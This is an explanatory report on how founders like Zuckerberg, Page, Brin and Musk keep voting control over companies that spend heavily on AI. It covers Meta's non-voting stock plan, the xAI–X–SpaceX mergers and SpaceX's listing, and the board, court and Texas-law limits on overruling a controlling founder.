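| Facebook, 2016 | Shareholder vote | Over 70% of disinterested shares | Abandoned in September 2017 |
| Meta, 2026 | Written consent | No vote held | On hold, trial due in April 2027 |

Libbey observes that the two cases ended very differently for shareholders. Neither produced a ruling after trial on whether a founder may do this, so neither is much of a guide to April. Unlike in those cases, nobody counted the opposition to the 2026 plan, because Zuckerberg used written consent, so the plaintiffs cannot cite a figure like 85 or 70 percent. The nearest substitute is the vote on the May 2026 proposal for one vote per share, which an estimated 84.9 percent of votes outside Class B supported.

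### Alphabet's twelve years with Class C

Since 2014, Alphabet has had the arrangement that Meta wants. It grants employees Class C stock, which gives tens of thousands of people a share of the ownership but no vote for directors.

This matters more at Alphabet than it would at Meta, because Page and Brin have a smaller margin. They hold 52.7 percent of 14.18 billion votes and would lose their joint majority if Alphabet issued about 770 million new one-vote shares, equal to about 6 percent of all its stock. Meta would have to issue one-vote shares equal to 47 percent of its stock before Zuckerberg lost his majority. Musk has over 80 percent of the votes at SpaceX, so the company could issue tens of billions of Class A shares without ending his majority.

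If Alphabet issued 500 million Class A shares to pay staff or build data centers, the two founders' portion of the votes would fall to 50.9 percent. If it issued Class C shares, which carry no vote, the founders would stay at 52.7 percent. Either way, their Class B shares would shrink from 6.1 to 5.9 percent of all the company's stock. Alphabet could issue Class C stock any number of times without the founders losing their majority as a result. In a company with only ten-vote and one-vote shares, a founder needs about 9.1 percent of the stock for a majority, but non-voting shares remove that minimum.

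### Discounts and unwilling buyers

Investors may pay less for a share without a vote. If Class C stock traded 3 percent below Class A, Meta would have to issue shares worth nearly $62 billion at the Class A price to raise $60 billion. Shareholders would bear the extra cost in proportion to their holdings, so Zuckerberg would bear only about 13 percent of it, although he would get most of the benefit of keeping voting power unchanged.

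Meta's Class C shares may trade at only a small discount to Class A. Class A holders cannot outvote Zuckerberg, so a buyer who gives up the vote loses little for now. The vote would be worth more if he sold or converted enough Class B shares to lose his majority, and a long-term investor might pay something for that possibility. Heavy trading would also help keep the discount small, because investors prefer shares they can sell quickly. Meta's board said it wanted a "deep and liquid" market for Class C to keep any discount small, and issuing Class C shares to every shareholder would put more than 2.5 billion of them into circulation at once.

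Some investors may refuse to buy non-voting stock at any likely price. A pension fund that objects to founder control can keep its existing shares and still decline to buy new ones that carry no vote. Meta's shares rose 1.58 percent in early trading on the day the pause became public, which may mean that investors welcomed the delay, but one morning's price movement is weak evidence.

Non-voting stock also does not protect a founder's share of the profits. If Meta sold $60 billion of it at October's prices, Zuckerberg's economic stake would drop from 13.4 to about 12.9 percent, just as it would with ordinary shares. Meta would still need to find buyers. Without them, it would have to sell voting shares, borrow or build fewer data centers, so investors who cannot outvote Zuckerberg can still limit his AI spending by refusing to buy the stock.

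## How xAI passed from a private company into SpaceX

Zuckerberg has to finance Meta's AI from Meta's own profits, lenders and shareholders. Musk controlled several companies, so he could merge the one spending heavily on AI into one with more money. xAI took over the social network X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. Musk was in charge of Grok throughout, but each deal changed who owned it and who paid for it.

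### The benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also takes on a legal duty to the public. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its record against that purpose every year and to publish a report.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* takes the date from a CNBC report based on records at the Nevada secretary of state's office. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, had found the filings, and Dailymotion, summarizing the same report, adds that xAI never published an impact report. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time of the change. A year later, in May 2025, his lawyer in that dispute still described xAI as a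 public benefit corporation in court filings.

Benefit corporation status probably would not have constrained Musk much, since he held most of the votes and outsiders rarely have standing to enforce a benefit corporation's purpose. But a yearly public report would have been useful at a company that otherwise disclosed almost nothing.

### Who owned xAI while it was private

By the end of 2025 xAI had sold five series of preferred stock, which pays its holders first if a company is sold or wound up. The first series sold at $1 a share and the fifth at $75.46, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus. Excluding shares held by X and SpaceX, the five series had raised about $31.7 billion.

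The first series carried ten votes a share, as did one class of xAI's common stock, while the later series carried one. When SpaceX bought xAI, it issued 121.7 million ten-vote shares and 321.7 million one-vote shares in exchange. The ten-vote shares were 27 percent of those issued but carried 79 percent of the votes. Most of them were exchanged for the first series, for which investors other than X had paid $750 million. That series alone had about 70 percent of the votes, although investors in the four later rounds had put in roughly $31 billion.

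SpaceX states that Musk held a majority of the votes in xAI, X and SpaceX in each year from 2023 to 2025, but the note in its accounts gives no percentages. Based on the shares exchanged, he could have held a majority of the votes in xAI with as little as 17 percent of its stock.

### The merger with X

Musk announced the terms of the first merger in a post on X. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt), as Fortune (2025) reported. In the all-stock deal, a new holding company acquired both X and the original xAI, exchanging one of its shares for each share of xAI and 2.776 for each share of X.

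Neither company had a market price to check those figures against, and neither had to publish its finances, as Ortutay (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*. Outside estimates were lower. xAI's previous funding round had reportedly valued it at $50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI acquires X at $33B valuation* (2025). Fidelity, an investor in both companies, had cut its valuation of X to about $12 billion by late 2024, according to TechSpot.

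In an all-stock merger, the valuations only determine how the two groups of shareholders divide the combined company. X's shareholders received 33/113 of it, or 29 percent. Under the two outside estimates, they would have received 12/62, or 19 percent. By that comparison, Musk's valuations shifted about a tenth of the combined company from xAI's shareholders to X's.

The comparison is rough because X's position had improved by March 2025. KSL's *Musk's xAI buys Musk's X social media platform for $33B* reports that brands had been returning and that X had performed better over the previous two quarters. X also held 250 million shares of xAI's first preferred series, a quarter of that series. At the $21.65 a share that investors had paid in xAI's latest round, X's stake would have been worth about $5.4 billion.

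Whether the valuations favored Musk himself depends on how much he owned on each side. Someone with a fraction p of xAI and a fraction q of X ended up with

(80p + 33q) / 113

of the combined company. If p and q are equal, the valuations make no difference to that person. A higher price for X benefits only people who own a larger fraction of X than of xAI. Neither company had to disclose Musk's fraction. The American Bazaar names Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Fidelity as investors in both, so they partly offset their own losses and gains. An investor in only one of the companies had more at stake.

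A merger normally needs the approval of both companies' boards and shareholders. Musk held majorities at X and xAI, so other shareholders could not outvote him at either company. They may still have had some say, since venture investors often negotiate a separate right to veto a merger. SpaceX's notes on the deal give the exchange ratio but not who set or approved it.

### What X's lenders and xAI got

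X's investors exchanged shares in a shrunken social network for shares in an AI company whose valuation was rising fast. In *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, Bensinger describes this as sharing xAI's value with the people who had helped Musk buy Twitter, though X's stake in xAI had already given them part of it.

Lenders also did well. Seven banks had lent $13 billion for the Twitter purchase and had been unable to sell the loans for two years. Investors' appetite for AI helped them sell the loans in February 2025, a month before the merger. Espen Robak, a valuation specialist quoted by KSL, expected the buyers of that debt to profit from the merger. A year later SpaceX repaid the loans early. It owed a penalty of about 7 percent on one of X's two main loans, a $6 billion loan with 9.5 percent interest, but no penalty on the other, a $6.5 billion loan.

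xAI gained X's data and its audience, which Musk put at more than 600 million active users, according to Saudi Gazette's *Elon Musk’s xAI acquires X in all-stock deal* (2025). It had some access to both already, having begun to offer Grok to X's users in November 2023. Under common ownership, though, the two companies no longer had to settle terms for the data between separate groups of investors. xAI also gained X's advertising revenue, along with loans that were expensive to carry. In 2024, when nearly all the debt in the combined accounts belonged to X, interest came to $1.58 billion, while X and xAI together had $2.62 billion in revenue.

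### The sale to SpaceX

SpaceX gave 0.1433 of its own shares for each xAI share. Employees and others who worked for xAI could instead take $75.46 in cash per share. Those terms valued SpaceX at about $527 a share, or $105.32 after a five-for-one split that May. SpaceX also paid an average of $105.32 when it bought back some Class A shares that spring. At that price, the stock it issued for xAI was worth about $233 billion, and it paid another $2.9 billion in cash. xAI's former shareholders ended up with about a fifth of SpaceX, excluding restricted shares that Musk had not yet earned.

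The exchange also preserved Musk's voting advantage, because holders of ten-vote xAI shares received ten-vote SpaceX shares and everyone else received one-vote shares. SpaceX cancelled the xAI shares it already owned.

The cash price of $75.46 matched what investors had paid in xAI's latest funding round, so people outside the deal had accepted it as a price for xAI. SpaceX's price is harder to judge. In October 2025 an outside valuation for staff options put a SpaceX share at $42.40, adjusted for the split, and the merger price four months later was about two and a half times that. Option valuations tend to be cautious, but SpaceX used the same $42.40 in its agreement to buy radio spectrum from EchoStar. A high SpaceX price worked against xAI's shareholders because it gave them fewer SpaceX shares for each xAI share.

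The ratio still looks generous to xAI on 2025 results. xAI's part of the business lost $6.4 billion before interest and tax, while the rest of SpaceX earned $3.8 billion. SpaceX paid a fifth of the combined company for xAI, so it was counting on growth.

SpaceX's notes on the merger again do not name the people who approved the ratio. Other parts of the prospectus show that independent review mattered because the board included, besides Musk, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, whose salary Musk set, and Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm was leasing xAI billions of dollars' worth of computing equipment. SpaceX did not plan to adopt a written policy requiring its audit committee to review deals with insiders until it listed its shares, four months after the merger. Independent directors may have examined the merger anyway, but that policy did not require them to.

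SpaceX's bank credit agreement limited the debt its subsidiaries could owe, and taking on xAI's borrowings broke that limit on the day of the purchase. SpaceX was in technical default until the banks waived it on March 2, 2026. The default had little immediate effect because SpaceX had no borrowings outstanding under the agreement at the end of 2025, but it suggests that SpaceX completed the purchase before resolving the debt limit with its lenders.

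On the same day, SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a company until it finds permanent funding. It used the loan to pay off the main debts of X and xAI for $18.9 billion, including $1.16 billion in early-repayment penalties. Interest on the old floating-rate loans was 6.5 to 7.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, compared with 0.75 to 1.75 points for the bridge loan. By saving about five points a year on $17.5 billion, SpaceX would recover the penalties in less than a year and a half. Lenders charged less because they were now relying on a company with a profitable satellite business, so SpaceX's other shareholders were in effect lending xAI their company's credit.

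The timing of the merger also benefited one xAI customer. xAI had given it warrants, rights to buy stock almost for free, which it would earn gradually as it paid for services. The merger turned all the warrants into SpaceX shares at once, including those the customer had not yet earned.

### Entities under common control

SpaceX accounted for both mergers as reorganizations, stating that Musk held a majority of the votes at each company. Accounting rules require this treatment when the merging companies have the same controlling owner. SpaceX therefore did not use the normal method for an acquisition, in which the buyer records the purchase at the price it paid and any amount above the value of the identifiable assets appears on its balance sheet as goodwill.

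SpaceX therefore carried over the assets of xAI and X at their existing book values and recorded no new goodwill. It also revised its past accounts as if the three companies had been one since 2023, or since xAI began operating.

The accounting treatment follows from the facts and is not an attempt to hide anything, but it limits what readers can learn. SpaceX did not record the $233 billion it paid in stock as the cost of an asset, so it will not have to write that cost down if xAI disappoints. It also published no separate accounts for xAI or X, and it reports Grok and X as one business, so investors cannot tell from its totals how much money Grok itself loses.

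### What the prospectus revealed

xAI and X had not had to publish these figures, even combined, while they were private. Two days after SpaceX bought xAI, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) called xAI's revenue small compared with SpaceX's and reported that much of it came from Musk's other businesses. The claim about Musk's other businesses is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, which shows $3.2 billion of AI revenue in 2025 after removing payments between the merged companies, with only about $6 million of that from Tesla.

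The table compares the AI business's results with those of the rest of SpaceX, in billions of dollars. The last row shows how much of the whole company's capital spending went to AI.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI operating loss | 3.97 | 1.56 | 6.36 | 2.47 |
| Operating profit of the rest of SpaceX | 0.47 | 2.03 | 3.77 | 0.53 |
| Capital spending on AI | 0.46 | 5.63 | 12.73 | 7.72 |
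| AI's share of capital spending | 10% | 50% | 61% | 76% |

The 2023 loss was nearly all a $3.8 billion write-down of intangible assets. The later losses came from building AI. Research and development in the AI business rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025, while revenue grew by only $0.6 billion. In 2025 the AI business spent about three dollars for every dollar of revenue, not counting most of its spending on data centers.

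Nearly all of the $22 billion the combined company owed at the end of 2025 came from X and xAI. X's loans made up $12.5 billion. xAI had borrowed another $5 billion in June 2025, most of it at a fixed 12.5 percent, a rate that lenders charge risky borrowers. The remaining $4.5 billion was a lease of AI hardware that accounting rules counted as a loan. SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses had borrowed hardly anything.

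SpaceX also took on xAI's legal problems. Several lawsuits alleged that Grok had turned images of women and children into sexual pictures, and the city of Baltimore named SpaceX as a defendant in one of them. X was contesting a 120 million euro fine from the European Commission for breaking the EU's rules on online platforms.

### The listing

On April 1, 2026, two months after buying xAI, SpaceX filed confidentially to go public, Axios reported. It published the filing in May. On June 11 it sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion and breaking the record of $29.4 billion that Saudi Aramco set in 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The price valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX officially listed on NASDAQ* (2026). The shares began trading the next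 day and closed at $160.95, up 19 percent, Michigan Public (2026) reported. At that price, people who had exchanged xAI stock for SpaceX stock in February at $105.32 a share had gained more than 50 percent on paper.

SpaceX sold shares to ordinary savers as well as institutions. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, which a German regulator approved for use in seven European countries, set aside up to a tenth of the initial offering for these savers. Their money went into AI as well as rockets and satellites, and SpaceX put AI computing first among its planned uses for the proceeds.

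With the extra shares that the banks bought, the sale raised about $86 billion, enough to cover a little over five quarters of AI capital spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on capital investment in its AI business, which it had renamed Super Intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

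The AI business's revenue reached $7.56 billion that quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier, and passed that of the Starlink satellite service. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) credits computing leases and the purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, among other things. Anthropic's contract alone would account for about half of the quarter's revenue if Anthropic paid the full $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice, which means much of the improvement depends on a competitor continuing to rent the chips.

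The new shareholders paid $86 billion for about 4.8 percent of the company's stock and about 1 percent of its votes. Musk kept more than 80 percent of the votes, so the buyers cannot overrule him on xAI's budget or who runs it. xAI's later private investors, who held one-vote shares, had also been in a small minority. Unlike those investors, the public shareholders get quarterly accounts and can sell their shares on the market on any trading day.

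## Who can remove or overrule a controlling founder

Anyone who wants to overrule Musk at SpaceX needs the help of his directors or a judge, and both have less power to act against him than they would against the founders of Meta or Alphabet.

### Dismissal by the board

Directors can normally dismiss a chief executive by majority vote, but SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk that way. The bylaws SpaceX adopted in June 2026 let a majority of the board remove any officer, with or without cause, subject to the rights of "the Founder". SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation*, defines the Founder as Musk and makes him chairman and chief executive for as long as he is willing to serve. Removing him from either post, or from the board, requires any necessary board approval and a majority of the Class B votes, and he holds more than nine-tenths of Class B.

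The clause leaves out his third title, chief technical officer. The directors could take that title away without his consent, but he would still be chief executive and direct the other officers.

Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, told Reuters that the provision was "not common", according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. He said that boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, officials responsible for public pension money in New York and California, wrote in *Letter to SpaceX re* in May 2026 that the structure was more restrictive than those at Meta, Alphabet or Snap.

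Meta follows the usual pattern. Seven of its twelve directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, but he would still have about 60 percent of the shareholder votes. He could sign a written consent removing those directors and electing others, who could reappoint him. Someone else might run Meta for only a few hours or days, so the dismissal would mainly be a public protest. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk even temporarily.

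Delaware's courts put a loose limit on a controlling shareholder's power to remove directors. In 2019 Eddie Lampert, who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown, used a written consent to remove two directors who were planning to liquidate part of the company against his wishes. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in January 2024 that a controlling shareholder who uses his votes this way must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. Lampert passed the test because he sincerely believed that the liquidation would destroy value. Zuckerberg could probably pass it too if he honestly believed that Meta was better off with him in charge.

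Page and Brin hold no executive post at Alphabet, so the board cannot remove them from one. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require two-thirds of the disinterested directors to approve before anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years can become chair. The founders can still replace the whole board if they vote together.

### Electing 51 percent of the directors

SpaceX's Class B holders alone elect 51 percent of the board, rounded up to a whole number, so they would choose five directors on a board of eight. Class A and Class B holders elect the remaining directors together. While Musk has 82 percent of all the votes, he decides both elections, so the rule gives him no additional control.

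The separate class vote would matter if Musk sold most of his stock. The ownership table that SpaceX (2026) published before the listing implies that other people held about 380 million Class B shares. Under the charter, the company can issue new ones only to Musk and his permitted transferees, so he needs slightly more than 380 million, about 3 percent of all SpaceX stock, to keep a majority of the class. If he sold everything else, he would have only about 19 percent of the total votes, but he could still appoint most of the board and veto his own dismissal. Without a separate class vote, a founder usually needs at least about 9.1 percent of the stock to keep control.

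Directors who turned against Musk would also have trouble acting faster than he could. A majority of the directors can call a special meeting on 24 hours' notice by telephone or email, and Musk, as a director, would get the notice. Class B holders can remove the directors they elected at any time by written consent, without cause or prior notice, so Musk could replace most of the board before the meeting opened.

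### Independent directors at a controlled company

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to leave executive pay and the choice of board candidates to independent directors. It exempts controlled companies, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, from these rules. The exemptions do not cover the audit committee. SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A* that it would use some of the exemptions and did not expect its compensation and nominating committees to be fully independent. It kept the option of using the others later.

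Meta also qualifies, but its *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require most of its directors to be independent anyway. Alphabet has the same rule. Each board wrote its company's guidelines and can revise them, and Alphabet describes its own as a flexible framework that creates no binding legal obligations.

Independent directors cannot outvote a controlling founder. They matter mainly in court, where judges give more weight to a deal between a company and its controller when independent people negotiated it.

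### Sale, gift, death and incapacity

A founder can lose his majority without any opponent if his ten-vote shares convert to one-vote shares, which happens at all three companies when he sells them to an outsider. SpaceX defines a transfer broadly, so signing away the vote on a share generally converts it too. Pledging shares for a loan does not convert them as long as the borrower keeps the vote, but foreclosure by the lender would. Musk promised the banks that ran the listing not to sell any stock for 366 days without their consent, so he is unlikely to lose votes through sales before June 2027.

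Musk's SpaceX shares keep their ten votes each when he gives them to eligible relatives, who are spouses, former spouses, domestic partners, parents, grandparents, descendants, siblings and siblings' descendants. The same applies if he transfers them to trusts for these people, companies that he and they wholly own, or nonprofits whose boards they mostly elect. Each recipient can pass the shares to their own relatives on the same terms. A grandchild could leave them to a spouse, and the spouse to a brother, and the shares would still carry ten votes each.

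No clause in SpaceX's charter converts the Class B shares when Musk dies or becomes incapacitated. In spring 2026 the Elon Musk Revocable Trust held 3.79 billion of them, about two-thirds of the class, with Musk as trustee. A successor trustee could elect most of the board with the trust's votes alone. The clause on removal would not protect the successor's job, because it protects only Musk, by name.

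Meta's conversion rules are similar. Under Facebook's *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2012), a Class B share converts on any transfer the charter does not exempt, and the whole class converts if holders of a majority of it choose to, which in practice means if Zuckerberg does. The exemptions listed in Facebook's 2012 prospectus included transfers to family members, to trusts for them and to entities they wholly own. Facebook also warned investors in the prospectus that if Zuckerberg controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a successor he had chosen.

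Facebook's abandoned 2016 plan for non-voting stock would have ended Zuckerberg's special votes after he stopped leading the company. He refused any such provision in 2026, and the charter Meta described in its October notice sets no end date for the ten-vote shares.

He would also keep a veto over mergers for some time after losing his majority. The 2012 charter requires separate Class B approval for a merger that changes control, or for a sale of substantially all the assets, until Class B has less than 35 percent of the votes. Because each Class B share has ten votes, that happens when Class B falls to about 5.1 percent of the voting stock. SpaceX's Class B shares carry a similar veto that lasts as long as any of them exist.

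Death has a different effect at Alphabet. When a founder dies, his Class B shares convert to shares with a tenth of the votes. Google set the rules when it listed its shares in 2004, and Alphabet took them over in 2015. Page and Brin may leave each other the vote on their shares, but those shares still convert nine months after the death. If Page, who has 27.4 percent of the votes, died first, Brin would end up with about 34 percent of a smaller total. If Brin died first, Page would have about 35 percent. Their joint control therefore ends no later than nine months after the first founder's death.

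None of the three companies has a fixed date on which the extra votes expire. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, wants unequal voting rights to end within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. In its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), sent days before SpaceX listed, the group asked Musk and his board for such a limit. The charter SpaceX signed a week later does not include one.

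### Suing a controller in Delaware

Meta and Alphabet are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law defines the fiduciary duties of their directors and controllers. A shareholder who thinks a director or controller has breached those duties can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

Judges rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, they defer to directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake. Courts apply a much stricter standard, called entire fairness, to deals in which the controlling shareholder has a personal interest. The defendants must prove that both the process and the price were fair, which often means a trial.

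Controllers can avoid that test by letting others decide on the deal. In April 2024, in a case about the dating company Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court held that this required approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the unaffiliated shareholders. Delaware's legislature relaxed the rule in March 2025, after Tesla had moved to Texas and newspapers had reported that Meta was considering a move. A controller now needs only one of the two approvals for most deals, and needs both only to take the company private.

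The 2025 law has two other provisions that favor controllers. Someone with less than a third of the votes no longer counts as a controlling shareholder, however much influence he has. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, a plaintiff needs substantial and specific facts to show otherwise. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected shareholders' constitutional challenge to the law in February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*.

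A committee approved Meta's plan for non-voting stock without a separate vote by outside shareholders. Under the earlier rule, Zuckerberg would have had to prove the plan was fair. The committee's approval can be enough under the new rule, so plaintiffs have good reason to challenge the independence of the committee's members.

Under the old standard, a Delaware court cancelled Musk's pay award at Tesla, but the state's Supreme Court later restored it. In 2018 Tesla granted Musk stock options worth up to about $56 billion if the company met a series of targets. A shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued. On January 30, 2024, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled that Musk had controlled the board's decision although he held only about 22 percent of the votes, found the deal unfair and cancelled it. Tesla's shareholders voted for the award again that June, but in December she refused to restore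 it. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award on December 19, 2025, holding that cancelling all of it was the wrong remedy because Musk had already done the work. It gave Tesla one dollar in damages.

Under the 2025 law, Musk's 22 percent would have been too little to make him a controlling shareholder, so a similar suit would now be much weaker from the start.

### Suing Musk in Texas

SpaceX became a Texas corporation on February 14, 2024, fifteen days after McCormick cancelled Musk's Tesla pay. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set portion of its stock, up to 3 percent. SpaceX chose the full 3 percent, which was about $53 billion of stock at the listing price. A federal court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company, though SpaceX expects that others may still challenge it.

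Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*, wrote that probably only Musk would own enough shares to sue, which is slightly too strong. Funds connected to Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, held 503 million shares before the listing, or close to 4 percent, but Gracias could easily be a defendant in such a suit. Shareholders may also pool their holdings, so several large index funds could together reach the 3 percent needed to sue, but they would have to agree to sue a founder whose company makes up part of their customers' savings.

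A group that met the threshold would face a higher burden of proof than in Delaware. Texas law presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest. A plaintiff must overcome that presumption and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A conflict of interest does not by itself make a director or officer liable. *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* (Ervine, 2026) cites the law professor Ann Lipton on how far this protects them. The company can also ask a court to rule at the start of a deal that the directors reviewing it are independent, and anyone who later disputes that needs new facts.

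SpaceX's charter removes another common basis for a lawsuit. Directors usually may not take for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to the company. SpaceX has given up its claim to any opportunity that reaches a director, unless it is offered to that director expressly and solely in their SpaceX role. Musk can therefore take an AI venture to another of his companies without breaching a duty to offer it to SpaceX. Delaware, too, lets companies waive such claims.

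The bylaws also require shareholders to bring every dispute with the company, its directors or its controller to the Texas Business Court, which began hearing cases in 2024. If another court refuses to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to private arbitration in Houston. If a judge rules out arbitration, it goes to federal court in Houston, and after that to the local state courts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026) points out that shareholders cannot sue as a class in any of these places.

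Federal law reserves claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, including most securities fraud claims, for federal courts, but SpaceX maintains that the Texas Business Court can hear them. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, argues in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that the company's lawyers expect the court to decline. That would send the claims to arbitration, where federal law most strongly protects bans on class actions. A lawyer Tully interviewed complained that arbitration eliminates appeals. SpaceX's version lets a judge overturn an award for legal error, but the parties must file the court papers for such a challenge under seal as far as the law permits.

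Derivative suits over a breach of duty are the kind most likely to concern Musk's own deals. These suits stay in the Business Court, so shareholders who meet the 3 percent threshold can still bring one before a public judge.

SpaceX shareholders would also find it hard to get a proposal about AI onto the agenda. At Alphabet, a church pension plan could put AI oversight to a vote. At SpaceX, a sponsor must have held 3 percent of the voting shares for six months and must solicit holders of 67 percent of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18 percent of the voting power, so no sponsor can reach 67 percent without soliciting Musk.

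| | Meta | Alphabet | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the board dismiss the founder from office? | Yes, but he can replace the board | Neither founder holds an executive office | Only with a Class B vote, which Musk controls |
| Who elects most of the directors? | Class A and B together | Class A and B together | Class B alone |
| What happens to the ten-vote shares at death? | They can pass to a chosen successor | They convert, at most nine months later | They can pass to relatives or trusts |
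| Fixed end date for the extra votes | None | None | None |
| Stock needed for a derivative suit | Any amount | Any amount | 3% of all shares |

### What a court could order about an AI program

A shareholder lawsuit about an AI program would probably resemble the one over Facebook's handling of user data. In 2018 shareholders began a derivative suit after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of users. They alleged that Zuckerberg and other directors had let the company break a 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, leading to a $5 billion fine in 2019. They wanted the defendants to repay the company about $8 billion. The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified.

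The defendants agreed to pay $190 million, a little over 2 percent of what the plaintiffs had sought. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) went to everyone who held Meta stock on December 5, 2025. The case took seven years and did not change Zuckerberg's voting power or his position at the company.

Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor whether their company obeys the law, and they can be personally liable if they knowingly ignore violations. This duty could apply to AI. Directors would risk liability if they read repeated warnings that a model was breaking privacy or safety law and did nothing. They would be much less likely to be held liable for approving a dangerous but legal model, because judges usually treat the choice of how much risk to take as a business decision.

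*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* further limits shareholders' ability to overrule a controlling founder in court. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most investors own stock in many companies, so Meta's directors harmed their own shareholders when they pursued Meta's profits at the expense of the wider economy. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the case on April 30, 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company and need not manage it to benefit their other investments.

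The decision matters for AI because much of the possible harm would fall outside the company. If Meta released a model that helped criminals attack hospitals or wiped out another industry's income, a shareholder who sued would have to show harm to Meta, together with disloyalty or bad faith. Showing that the damage to society exceeded Meta's profit would not be enough. Directors may still slow an AI program for safety's sake, since they can nearly always connect caution to the company's long-term value, but under the ruling shareholders cannot force them to.

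A Delaware court has strong powers over particular transactions. It can block a stock issue, undo a sale of chips to another of the founder's companies, make a controller repay what he gained and order the company to show its records to a shareholder. If two groups claim to be the board, it can decide which one is. It can also remove a director, but only after a felony conviction connected with the job or a judgment that the director was disloyal, and only if he acted in bad faith and removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. If a court removed Zuckerberg this way, he would lose his board seat but keep his shares.

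A judge in a shareholder suit would almost certainly not decide which abilities to train, how much compute to assign or what instructions to give a model, because fiduciary law has no standard for a good training run. A judge could order a company to stop a specific illegal act, including one that involves AI, but would leave the AI program to the directors, whom the founder chooses.

Governments can act more directly on AI systems. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models trained on its users' pictures. Foreign courts can also pressure a founder through his other businesses. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not yet own. The court also blocked X nationwide, then lifted the ban that October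 after X complied with its orders.

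## Chips, money and staff moved among Musk's companies

Shareholders who sue Musk over AI are likely to complain about what he has moved between his companies. He is chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla, and before the mergers of 2025 and 2026 he also ran X and xAI as separate companies. Tesla trains its own AI to drive its cars and control a humanoid robot. SpaceX put his stake in Tesla at about 20 percent in November 2025, so Tesla's other shareholders can outvote him. Even so, xAI has drawn on Tesla for engineers, money and a place in the queue for chips.

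### Nvidia processors reserved for Tesla

In June 2024 CNBC reported on emails between Nvidia employees about Musk's chip orders. A memo from December 2023 described him giving X priority over Tesla. Nvidia would send X 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla, and Tesla would get the 12,000 that X had ordered for January and June 2024. The H100 was then Nvidia's leading processor for training AI models. CNBC valued the processors at more than $500 million and reported that the change delayed Tesla's supply by months.

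Musk did not deny the swap. He replied on X that Tesla had nowhere to turn the processors on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. He added that an extension to Tesla's Texas factory would soon house 50,000 of them. His explanation is plausible, because chips are useless without power and cooling, and the swap delayed Tesla's chips rather than taking them away. But Musk had told investors that April that Tesla had about 35,000 H100s running, and the delayed shipment was equal to a third of that.

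His answer also doesn't address the value of Tesla's place in the queue. Buyers were competing for H100s in late 2023, and an unrelated company would probably have had to pay Tesla for its earlier delivery date. Nvidia's staff described a chip-for-chip exchange. Musk was in charge of both companies in the exchange, so nobody had to negotiate a price.

### Batteries, services and leased computers

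SpaceX had to list its dealings with insiders when it prepared to sell shares to the public. The table shows the largest categories, in millions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
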